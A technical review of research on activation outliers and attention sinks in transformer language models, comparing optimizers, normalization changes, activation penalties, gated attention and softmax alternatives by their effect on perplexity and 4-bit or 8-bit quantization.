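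The improvement is surprising, because about 40 percent of the model's parameters couldn't learn. The most likely explanation is that the original training settings were poor, since the model was trained on only 5 billion tokens at a fairly low learning rate. The improvement is therefore little evidence that smaller outliers are better. The result does show that this model's peak activation could fall by 70 percent without any sign of trouble in training.

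## What is lost when outliers are suppressed without a replacement?

Testing whether outliers are useful requires training a model that never forms them and has no built-in replacement for them. Qiu and colleagues came close by capping every activation, but the cap also blocked gradients, so it is hard to know whether the missing outliers or the blocked gradients did the damage. Other groups left activations uncapped and instead changed what makes them grow: the optimizer, the normalization or the training loss. Their models mostly predict about as well as ordinary ones. However, one long training run suggests that prediction gets worse, and many of the comparisons are too coarse to detect declines as small as those seen with the caps.

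### Removing the preferred dimensions

It is odd that outliers sit in single dimensions, because most of a transformer treats all dimensions alike. Blocks read the residual stream through matrices, which can read a mixture of all 4,096 dimensions as easily as a single one. In the usual setup, the two exceptions are RMSNorm, which multiplies each dimension by its own gain, and Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately.

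This preference has a large effect on the peak. The first token's vector in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 2,970, nearly all of it in two dimensions. If the same length were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each entry would be only about 46.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tried to remove both sources of the preference. They replaced Adam with Muon, which handles the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. It treats the gradient $G$ as a set of directions ($U$ and $V$) with strengths ($\Sigma$), and makes all the strengths equal:

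$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\mapsto\; UV^{\top}.$$

No weight gets a scale of its own. They also replaced RMSNorm's list of gains with one learned number $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{SSNorm}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Early trials used a fixed number instead. Depending on its value, training either started very slowly or became unstable later. The researchers concluded that a transformer has to adjust the overall scale of its activations as it learns. This fits the view that scale control is useful, whatever provides it.

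The remaining change is to the embedding table, which holds each token's initial vector. Using Muon there slowed training by a further 6 percent, so they kept Adam for the table and added a learned square matrix after it to spread out any outliers that formed. They added another such matrix before the output layer. Both matrices can be merged into the neighboring weights after training.

Park and colleagues tested these changes in a LLaMA-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The 4-bit scores in the table are for models whose weights, activations, and stored keys and values are all in 4 bits.

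| Training method | Excess kurtosis | WikiText perplexity | Average on ten tasks | Average in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon and embedding matrices | 703.23 | 12.3 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon and single gain | 66.69 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
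| Muon, single gain and embedding matrices | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Muon by itself removed few of the outliers, so comparing the second row with the last separates its effect from theirs. Both models used Muon, but one had enormous outliers and the other had essentially none. The model without outliers had slightly better (lower) perplexity but scored 0.1 points lower on the tasks, so suppressing the outliers did no visible harm at this length of training.

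Adding the embedding matrices to the model with ordinary gains raised perplexity from 11.4 to 12.3. The loss of outliers is unlikely to have caused this increase, because adding the same matrices to the single-gain model removed its remaining outliers without raising perplexity.

Low kurtosis doesn't rule out the rescaling that Qiu and colleagues describe. The divisor in RMSNorm depends only on a vector's length. A large component spread over all the dimensions therefore shrinks the other features as much as one of the same length confined to a single dimension, but it would barely raise kurtosis.

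### A possible cost at a trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained two models on a trillion tokens, one with Adam and one with all three changes. At 4-bit precision, the model without outliers averaged 35.7 on the ten tasks. The Adam model averaged 26.5, which is close to guessing on most of them. The paper's abstract reports kurtosis of 0.04 and 1,818.56 alongside these scores, but those values come from the 100-billion-token runs.

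Without quantization the order reverses. The Adam model averaged 45.9 and the other 44.4.

| Task, without quantization | Adam | All three changes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| HellaSwag | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| ARC (science questions) | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA | 23.9 | 22.4 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| WinoGrande | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0 | 40.4 |
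| PIQA | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 43.6 | 44.4 |

The new model did worse than Park and colleagues' own Adam model on nine of the ten tasks, though they call its performance comparable to that of open models trained with Adam. Chance in the choice of questions can't easily explain the difference. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the gap of 2.7 points is roughly four times its standard error. A second pair of training runs might still give a different gap.

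The cause of the difference is unclear because no trillion-token model was trained with Muon alone. The loss of outliers could explain it, but so could Muon, whose learning rate of 0.0005 may have suited the shorter runs better than the long one. The single gain could also limit the model in some way unrelated to outliers. Still, the gap grew from 0.1 points at 100 billion tokens to 1.5 at a trillion, as one would expect if outliers had a benefit that appears late in training. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to remove outliers, and the obvious next experiment would be a long run with Muon alone.

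Muon evidently makes a model easier to compress in some way that kurtosis doesn't measure. Park and colleagues applied a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that spreads large values over many dimensions, inside the feed-forward blocks of the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The Muon model's 4-bit average rose from 29.0 to 38.4, almost the 38.9 that the outlier-free model reached with the same transform. The Adam model stayed at 26.9, although its kurtosis was only slightly higher than the Muon model's.

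After training, engineers can also repair much of the damage that outliers do to quantized models. On the trillion-token Adam model, a method that learns suitable rotations reduced 4-bit WikiText perplexity from 14,476 to 14.94, compared with 13.66 for the outlier-free model. If removing outliers does reduce accuracy, this option gives engineers less reason to remove them for the sake of quantization.

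### Other optimizers

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, kept Adam's separate scaling but rotated the gradients first, so that the scaling no longer lined up with individual dimensions. They called this optimizer OrthoAdam and combined it with a change to softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{1 + \sum_i \exp(s_{ti})},$$

where $s_{tj}$ is the score that token $t$ gives to token $j$. The weights can now sum to less than one, as if there were an extra token with a score of zero and an empty value. This gives attention somewhere else to go, so the experiment is not entirely free of replacements.

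The softmax change alone ended the first token's dominance in attention, but the largest reduction in outliers also required OrthoAdam. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues, in which adding a key and value fixed at zero did not prevent massive activations. With both changes, kurtosis in a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 fell from 351.0 to 3.0, probably on the scale where a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Perplexity was the same or slightly lower at every model size tested. This is good evidence that the two changes together are harmless, but the softmax change may now do some of what the outliers did.

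A cleaner test comes from He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They used SOAP, an optimizer that chooses its rotation from the gradients and then applies AdamW, Adam's usual variant, in the rotated space. To measure outliers, they took the root-mean-square size $s_j$ of each dimension over all tokens and calculated

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\big)^2}.$$

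This equals 1 if all dimensions are equally large and $d$ if only one is nonzero. The models in the table have 125 million parameters and were trained on about 12 billion tokens. The versions without normalization use a different block, described below.

| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
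| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| No normalization | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| No normalization | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
| No normalization | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

In the pre-norm model, SOAP removed most of the outliers while lowering perplexity by 4 percent. SOAP learns faster per step than AdamW regardless of outliers, so the improvement does not show that they were harmful. But any harm from losing them was smaller than SOAP's gain.

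Adam's step is the learning rate times $m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $m$ is a weight's recent average gradient and $v$ its recent average squared gradient. A larger $\epsilon$ weakens the separate scaling of weights with small gradients. In a pre-norm model with 7 billion parameters, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower. The slowdown probably came from the weaker scaling rather than from the loss of outliers, because removing the normalization in the same setting also brought peak kurtosis below 10, without slowing training.

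### Removing or moving the normalization

He and colleagues first tried simpler forms of normalization. Removing the learned gains did not help, and under AdamW that version had the highest kurtosis of all. Park and colleagues cite this work as showing that removing the gains prevents outliers, but that is true only with a suitable optimizer. In their own models, a single gain worked well with Muon. The outliers seem to depend on the combination of optimizer and normalization.

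He et al. then removed the normalization from the input of every block. To keep training stable, they multiplied each block's output by roughly one over the square root of the model's depth and normalized the queries and keys within each attention head. Normalizing the queries and keys prevents entropy collapse, in which attention scores become so large that each token attends to only one other. Outside the queries and keys, one large entry can no longer shrink the others, so outliers cannot rescale a block's input.

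The resulting models predicted as well as pre-norm ones. On a collection of books, both reached a perplexity of 13.9 at 1.2 billion parameters and 16.2 at 320 million, and at 100 million the model without normalization was slightly better (18.9 against 19.1). These runs used only 3 to 4 billion tokens. A later run with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens came close to the pre-norm loss, as did the 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on just 6 billion tokens. He and colleagues did very little tuning at these sizes and used settings chosen for the pre-norm model, which if anything gave that model an advantage.

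They also offer an explanation of why the change works. Scale the activations so that their mean square is 1, and let $x_\alpha$ be the vector of token $\alpha$ and $c_i$ the list of values in dimension $i$ over all $n$ tokens. Then

$$\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2 = n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt} + \sum_{i\ne j}(c_i\cdot c_j)^2.$$

The left side of the equation is large when the tokens' vectors resemble one another. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, the layer with the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, also had the most similar tokens, with an average correlation peaking above 0.8. He and colleagues infer that similarity between tokens encourages outliers. But the equation holds whether similarity causes outliers or the reverse, and a dimension that is large at every token would itself make the vectors point the same way.

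Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalization in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. (Their settings list 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which would be only 10 billion, but this is probably a misprint for 50,000 steps.)

| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
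| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalizing a block's output limits how much it can add to the stream. With a gain of 1, no entry of the output can exceed 64, so a peak of 520 would require at least eight blocks to add to the same entry. The learned gains can raise that limit, but a single block no longer produces values in the thousands.

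None of the three variants predicted worse than the ordinary model. The one that normalizes before and after each block did best, with a loss about 0.03 lower. Like SOAP, the extra normalization may help for reasons unrelated to outliers, and a benefit of that size could hide a small harm from losing them.

### The disagreement over Dynamic Tanh

The bottom row of that table is hard to reconcile with the result of Qiu and colleagues, who found that the same replacement raised the loss by 0.252. An increase of that size would raise perplexity from 10.1 to 13.0, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured 10.0. The difference is too large to be explained by rounding.

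The most likely explanation is the learning rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0003 and apparently used the same rate for Dynamic Tanh. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043 but had to use 0.0005 for Dynamic Tanh, so their Dynamic Tanh model took steps about a ninth as large as those of the model it was compared with.

Lowering the learning rate can raise loss even in a model with its outliers intact. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut their ordinary model's learning rate to a quarter, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of 0.16 in loss. A ninefold cut in learning rate could plausibly account for most of the 0.252 difference in loss.

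One of Qiu and colleagues' own results also suggests this. Adding gated attention to the Dynamic Tanh model let them quadruple the learning rate, and the loss fell by 0.175. The same gate lowered the ordinary model's loss by only 0.007. Unless the gate helps far more without normalization, most of the improvement came from the higher learning rate. Testing this would require a control that is missing, an ordinary model trained at a learning rate of 0.0005. If its loss were also about 0.25 higher than at the usual rate, Dynamic Tanh would do no harm beyond limiting the learning rate.

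That limit would still be a disadvantage where high learning rates help. It matters less in the 7-billion-parameter model, which gained almost nothing from higher rates. It is also unclear whether outliers make high rates possible. He and colleagues trained models without normalization at 0.001, the rate at which Dynamic Tanh diverged, but training was unstable unless they controlled the attention scores. The groups used different data, model sizes and batch sizes, so their learning rates are not strictly comparable, but runaway attention scores explain Dynamic Tanh's divergence at least as well as the loss of rescaling does.

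### Penalizing large activations

The most direct way to suppress outliers, apart from a cap, is to make them costly during training. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, added a penalty to the loss. With $A^{(l)}$ as the activations after layer $l$ of $L$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{mean}\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(l)}|}{\tau}\right)^4\right], \qquad \tau = 3,\ \lambda = 0.01.$$

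(The penalty also adds a tiny constant to $\tau$ to avoid numerical problems.) Because of the fourth power, the penalty falls almost entirely on very large entries. Suppose one entry in a text of 1,000 tokens stays at 20 through every layer of a model with a width of 4,096. It adds about 0.000005 to the loss. An entry that stays at 2,557 adds about 1,300, hundreds of times the whole prediction loss, so the penalty in effect forbids massive activations.

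Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on web text. The perplexities in the table come from training in the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

| Parameters | Peak, ordinary | Peak, with penalty | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 823 | 17 | 20.04 | 18.68 |
| 350 million | 24,563 | 19 | 16.77 | 15.18 |
| 774 million | 32,361 | 18 | 14.78 | 13.79 |
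| 1.6 billion | 32,889 | 19 | 13.84 | 12.39 |

It is safer to conclude from the table that the penalty did no visible harm than that outliers are harmful. Perplexity is 7 to 10 percent lower without outliers, but probably because the ordinary models were poorly trained. The ordinary models with 350 and 774 million parameters appear to have collapsed during training, in which case their figures come from the best copies saved before the collapse. No other experiment on suppression found an improvement this large. In five image models, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in either direction.

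The ordinary model of Qiu and colleagues diverged when they capped activations at 100, but Liang and colleagues used a penalty to keep activations at or below 20 without trouble. Unlike the cap, the penalty produces a gradient that shrinks oversized values. The architectures also differ, but this contrast is a further reason to attribute the capped models' failure to the cap itself.

The penalty is most useful for training in 8-bit floating point. In the version of this format that Liang and colleagues discuss, the largest value is 448, so an activation of 30,000 doesn't fit. Their models trained without the penalty failed in this format, with perplexities between 67 and 179. The penalized models came close to their 16-bit results and trained 36 percent faster than in 16 bits. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the penalized models reached perplexities of 12.24 and 12.02, but there are no 16-bit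 models of those sizes trained without the penalty for comparison. It is therefore unknown whether the penalty worsens perplexity at the sizes where it would reduce computation the most.

Liang and colleagues go further and call outliers a mechanical artifact of training. They fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and still found activations above 1,000, while real text produced none above 10 in an untrained copy. This shows that the trained weights create outliers whatever the input, which agrees with the finding that almost any first token triggers them. The outliers could still be useful, because a network that needed a constant, or a token that heads could safely attend to, would also learn weights that produce large values regardless of the text.

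### How small a cost could these experiments detect?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations can disappear "without measurable degradation" in language modeling, but they round perplexity to one decimal place, so small differences might not appear in their results. Two models that both score 10.1 could differ by almost 0.1 in perplexity, which is about 0.01 in loss at that level.

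Most of the effects that Qiu and colleagues report are smaller. Where capped models trained successfully, the cap raised the loss by 0.001 to 0.006. Even changing the activation function in SwiGLU, which had an effect of 0.011, would be near the limit of what the 7-billion-parameter experiments could detect. An increase of 0.006 could therefore be present in every row of the normalization table. Apart from Dynamic Tanh, the two papers' measurements are compatible, although the papers sound as if they disagree about whether suppression does harm.

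Whether such an increase in loss matters depends on how hard it is to offset by other means. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled their training data to 200 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5, a drop of about 0.06 in loss. At that rate, offsetting an increase of 0.006 would take roughly 7 percent more training data, and offsetting 0.01 would take about 12 percent more. A researcher studying a small model could ignore this, but it might matter to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The company would also weigh it against the savings from cheaper arithmetic.

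Repeated training runs would help to establish which of the small differences are real, but none of these comparisons includes them. He and colleagues give margins of error for their 8-bit results, but they calculated these by quantizing the same trained model three times, so the margins don't measure how much a second training run would differ. By the Qwen Team's estimate of noise, an effect of 0.006 is probably real and one of 0.001 is doubtful, though smaller models or shorter runs may be noisier.

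Tuning is a bigger problem than chance. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model improved from 10.1 to 10.0 when its learning rate doubled. That gain is as large as Dynamic Tanh's apparent advantage, which may mean only that a learning rate of 0.0003 was slightly too low for the ordinary model. Researchers should find the best settings for each design separately, but few can afford to at these sizes. Using settings chosen for the ordinary model can exaggerate the harm from suppression, while comparing against a poorly tuned baseline, such as the collapsed GPT-2 models, can hide it.

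Training length may matter most. If Park and colleagues had stopped at 100 billion tokens, they could reasonably have reported a perfect match. Theirs is the only comparison among these experiments that continued to a trillion tokens, and many current models train on more than 10 trillion.

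## What is lost when another component takes over the work?

In their trillion-token experiment, Park and colleagues removed the outliers without giving the model another way to do the outliers' work. Other groups have added an explicit way to reduce a head's output, such as a gate, to the attention block, and some have trained these models on as many as 3.5 trillion tokens. In direct comparisons, models with gates predict slightly better than ordinary ones. Replacing softmax altogether has had mixed results.

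### Gated attention at scale

Bondarenko and colleagues had shown that gates shrink outliers in small models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested the idea at a much larger scale. (Qiu also led the later study of outlier-driven rescaling.) Their gate sits between the heads and the output matrix $W_O$, which combines what the heads produce. If $Y$ holds the heads' outputs and $X$ the normalized vectors that the block reads, the gated output is

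$$Y' = Y \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(XW_\theta),$$

where $W_\theta$ is learned. There can be one gate value for each head or one for each channel of its output. The researchers also tried gates on the queries, keys and values, and after $W_O$. They compared these positions in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens.

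| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 | 53.30 |
| Gate on head outputs, per channel | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |
| Gate on head outputs, per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Gate on values, per channel | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.17 | 53.97 |
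| Gate on queries, per channel | 201 million | 5.981 | 58.74 | 53.97 |
| Gate on keys, per channel | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.18 | 50.49 |
| Gate after $W_O$ | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.41 | 50.87 |

The best gate lowered perplexity by 4.4 percent, or about 0.045 in loss. Extra parameters can't explain much of this. The gate with one value per head added only 1.6 million parameters and got nearly 90 percent of the improvement, while adding 201 million parameters through more query heads lowered perplexity far less.

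The gain was smaller in dense models (those without experts) with 1.7 billion parameters, where the researchers narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep total size equal. After 400 billion tokens of training, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404. In a separate pair of runs on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered it from 6.180 to 6.130, a difference of about 0.008 in loss, and the gated model scored higher on all six benchmarks. Most of these runs used settings tuned for the ungated model, so the comparison did not favor the gate.

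A gain of 0.008 is small, but it matters more here that the gated model did no worse. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model fell behind at a trillion tokens, while the gated model was still ahead at 3.5 trillion. If losing massive activations caused Park and colleagues' model to fall behind, a gate seems to compensate. However, the two experiments differ in other ways. The gated models used AdamW, and gates of this kind leave outlier dimensions largely in place.

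### How much of the gain comes from losing the sinks?

A gate can improve a model for reasons unrelated to outliers. In an ordinary attention head, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the head's part of $W_O$, so the two act as a single matrix. Its rank is at most 128, the length of the head's value vectors, which limits what the head can compute. A gate between the two matrices relaxes that limit because it is nonlinear. This explains why a gate placed after $W_O$, where it no longer separates the two matrices, hardly helped.

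Qiu and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the gate with RMSNorm, applied separately to each head's output. Perplexity fell to 5.847, which is about two thirds of the improvement the gate gave. RMSNorm can't turn a head off and, if anything, undoes a no-op, because it scales even a tiny output up to standard size. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a new way for heads to do nothing.

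Other variants show more directly how the gate affects sinks and outliers. The table below orders them by how open their gates were on average. The activation figure is the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers, so it is lower than the single peaks in earlier sections.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation, layer average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
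| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same values for every head | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Fixed, whatever the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Of the six gates, those that stayed more open had more attention going to the first token and larger activations. The last gate adds the same kind of nonlinearity as the others but cannot cut a head's output by more than half, and with it the sinks and outliers returned almost in full. This is expected if the model had been using sinks and outliers to reduce the output of heads.

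In the gated model, the gate reduced the average magnitude of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05. The ordinary model's outputs were already close to 0.05, so its heads evidently keep their outputs small too, with the help of sinks. This is also good evidence that keeping outputs small was useful work, and that sinks and the outliers behind them were one way of doing it.

The same table gives little evidence that the outliers were harmful. The model with its gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 kept nearly all of them and still achieved almost half of the perplexity gain. Sharing the gate across heads left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token, compared with 7.3 percent for separate gates, but perplexity differed by only 0.009. Qiu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to sparsity, meaning that most gate values are close to zero and depend on the current token. A sink can only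 reduce a head's whole output, while a per-channel gate can keep some of that output and discard the rest, so the gated model may perform better because its gate is more selective than a sink.

### Higher learning rates and longer texts

Gates also kept training stable at higher learning rates, although those rates brought almost no benefit in perplexity. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without gates, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with them. In a longer run with larger batches, the model without gates diverged at 0.008, while the gated model reached 7.078, slightly better than its 7.101 at a rate of 0.0053.

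Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make training more stable because large ones cause rounding errors in 16-bit training. But they conclude from a follow-up test that large activations in the residual stream are not the only cause of instability. They clipped the output of every attention and feed-forward block at 300, and then at 100, before it entered the stream, and the ungated model still failed to converge properly at a learning rate of 0.008. Clipping can itself harm training, so the test doesn't rule out some contribution from outliers.

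The largest difference appeared on long texts. The researchers trained the 3.5-trillion-token models further on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended their context length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales position information. They tested the models on RULER, a set of long-text retrieval and reasoning tasks.

| Text length | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
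|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Sinks did almost no harm within the length that both models had trained on. The gap appeared only when YaRN changed the position information without further training. Qiu and colleagues think that sinks depend on a learned balance of attention scores, which the change upsets, whereas gates don't rely on those scores. This explanation is plausible, but they offer no theory to support it and did not test whether a little training at the new length would close the gap. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that the evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, short of what developers now deploy.

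### Attention weights that need not sum to one

A gate leaves softmax alone and corrects its output afterwards. The alternative is to drop the rule that makes attention weights sum to one. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, computed each weight separately. If $s_{tj}$ is the score that token $t$ gives to token $j$ and $n$ is the length of the text, the weight is

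$$a_{tj} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_{tj} - \log n).$$

With 4,096 tokens all scoring 0, each weight is about 0.00024 and the weights sum to about 1, as in softmax. If every score falls to −5, the sum drops to 0.007 and the head outputs almost nothing, without needing a sink. A single token with a score of 10 still gets a weight of 0.84.

Without the $-\log n$ term, the sigmoid models' attention outputs were far too large at the start of training, and the models learned poorly. With it, a 1-billion-parameter sigmoid model matched softmax on texts of 2,048 tokens, averaging 49.5 percent on a set of benchmarks against softmax's 49.4. At 4,096 tokens, training became slightly unstable and the sigmoid model fell behind, scoring 48.2 against 49.2. Adding a normalization layer after attention closed the gap. With that layer in both models, sigmoid scored 50.2 and softmax 49.4 at 1 billion parameters,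 and sigmoid scored 59.6 and softmax 59.0 at 7 billion.

So models of these sizes don't need softmax's constraint that attention weights sum to one, but the sigmoid model needed help with scale on longer texts. This fits the later rescaling study, in which Qiu and colleagues attribute the instability of sigmoid attention to losing softmax's control over output size. Ramapuram and colleagues compared performance rather than outliers, so their result bears on outliers only indirectly, through Gu and colleagues' finding that attention sinks disappear under sigmoid attention.

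A second replacement shows a clear cost in a larger model. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, changed softmax to

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{tj}} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_i |e^{s_{ti}} - 1|}.$$

A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. The token also still receives a gradient, so a head whose weights are all zero can recover. The researchers trained 340-million-parameter models on 52 billion tokens and 1.8-billion-parameter models on 104 billion tokens.

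| Measure | Softmax, 340M | Softpick, 340M | Softmax, 1.8B | Softpick, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Kurtosis | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
| WikiText perplexity, per word | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 36.3% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| SciQ accuracy | 83.2% | 83.6% | 90.1% | 87.0% |

The final training loss was only 0.004 higher than with softmax in the smaller model, but 0.12 higher in the larger one. The larger increase is more than ten times the effect of most changes in this literature, and the larger model's accuracy fell on every benchmark.

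One of two causes Zuhri and colleagues suggest is that irrelevant tokens dilute relevant ones. Suppose one relevant token scores 3 and ten irrelevant tokens score −3. The relevant token gets a weight of 0.67 with softpick and 0.98 with softmax. With a thousand irrelevant tokens, its weight falls to 0.02 with softpick and 0.29 with softmax. Retrieval therefore weakens much faster with softpick than with softmax as texts get longer. Rescaling the scores to compensate did not help.

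The other candidate is dead heads, which the researchers define as heads with almost no output on at least 95 percent of tokens. At the end of training, they made up 9 percent of heads in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger, 1.8-billion-parameter model. "Dead" is misleading for the smaller model, because removing those heads raised its perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4. They did little on most tokens but mattered on the rest, much like the dormant heads that Guo and colleagues describe. In the larger model, removing them raised perplexity only from 20.9 to 21.5, which suggests that a fifth of its heads were wasted.

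Both problems come from Softpick's formula and can be explained without assuming that outliers are useful. Gated models with 15 billion parameters performed better even though they lost most of their attention sinks. The larger Softpick model also used settings chosen for softmax, so better tuning might recover some of the lost performance.

### A learned sink inside softmax

OpenAI made a smaller change in GPT-OSS, its open-weight models of 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned term in the softmax denominator of each head, which lets the head pay no attention to any token. If $b$ is that head's learned number,

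$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(s_{tj})}{\exp(b) + \sum_i \exp(s_{ti})}.$$

If $b = 2$, $\exp(b)$ is about 7.4, and the weights on four tokens that all score 0 sum to 4/11.4, or 0.35, so the head passes on about a third of its usual output. If one token's score rises to 5, the weights sum to 0.95 and the head passes on almost all of its usual output. The softmax variant that Kaul and colleagues used, with 1 added to the denominator, is the case where $b$ is fixed at 0.

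*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, groups this design with the explicit keys and values that Sun, Chen and colleagues added to GPT-2, and calls them all learnable attention biases. The algebra suggests a different grouping. If $u_t$ is the ordinary softmax output and $Z_t$ is the sum of $\exp(s_{ti})$ over the real tokens, the head now returns

$$\frac{Z_t}{\exp(b) + Z_t}\,u_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\log Z_t - b)\,u_t.$$

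That is a gate that adds no constant and opens when the head finds strong matches. Unlike the gates above, it has no weights of its own for evaluating the context, and its setting changes with the length of the text. With $b = 2$ and a thousand tokens scoring 0, the head would pass on 99 percent of its output even though nothing in the text matched.

Sliding-window attention, which lets each token see only a fixed number of recent tokens, limits that drift. It also makes a replacement sink more valuable, because the first token soon passes out of view and can't serve as one. Half of GPT-OSS's layers have a window of 128 tokens. Xiaomi copied the learned sink for its windowed model, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that it substantially improves such architectures. That improvement is further evidence that heads benefit from having somewhere to put surplus attention.

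Learned sinks seem to replace outliers less well than gates do. Zuhri and colleagues compared several designs at 340 million parameters, in runs of 10,000 steps that were too short for meaningful benchmark scores.

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 6,453 | 271 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 16.4% | 574 | 84 |
| Learned sink | 8.8% | 1,800 | 107 |
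| Gate on head outputs | 2.0% | 136 | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 282 | 59 |
| Softpick with only positive scores in the denominator | 25.6% | 11,055 | 312 |

The bottom row helps explain what a replacement has to provide. In that version, the weights sum to one whenever any score is positive, so a head can switch off completely but can't partly reduce its total attention. This version kept most of its sinks and had larger outliers than softmax. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* concludes that any change that lets a head give out less total attention removes the sink, but this result and at least one released model suggest otherwise.

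*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though the model has learned sinks. Gpt-oss-20b also has learned sinks, but they did not prevent enormous outliers. Chen and colleagues found that its activations jump in the early or middle layers and then stay high, much as they do in LLaMA2-7B.

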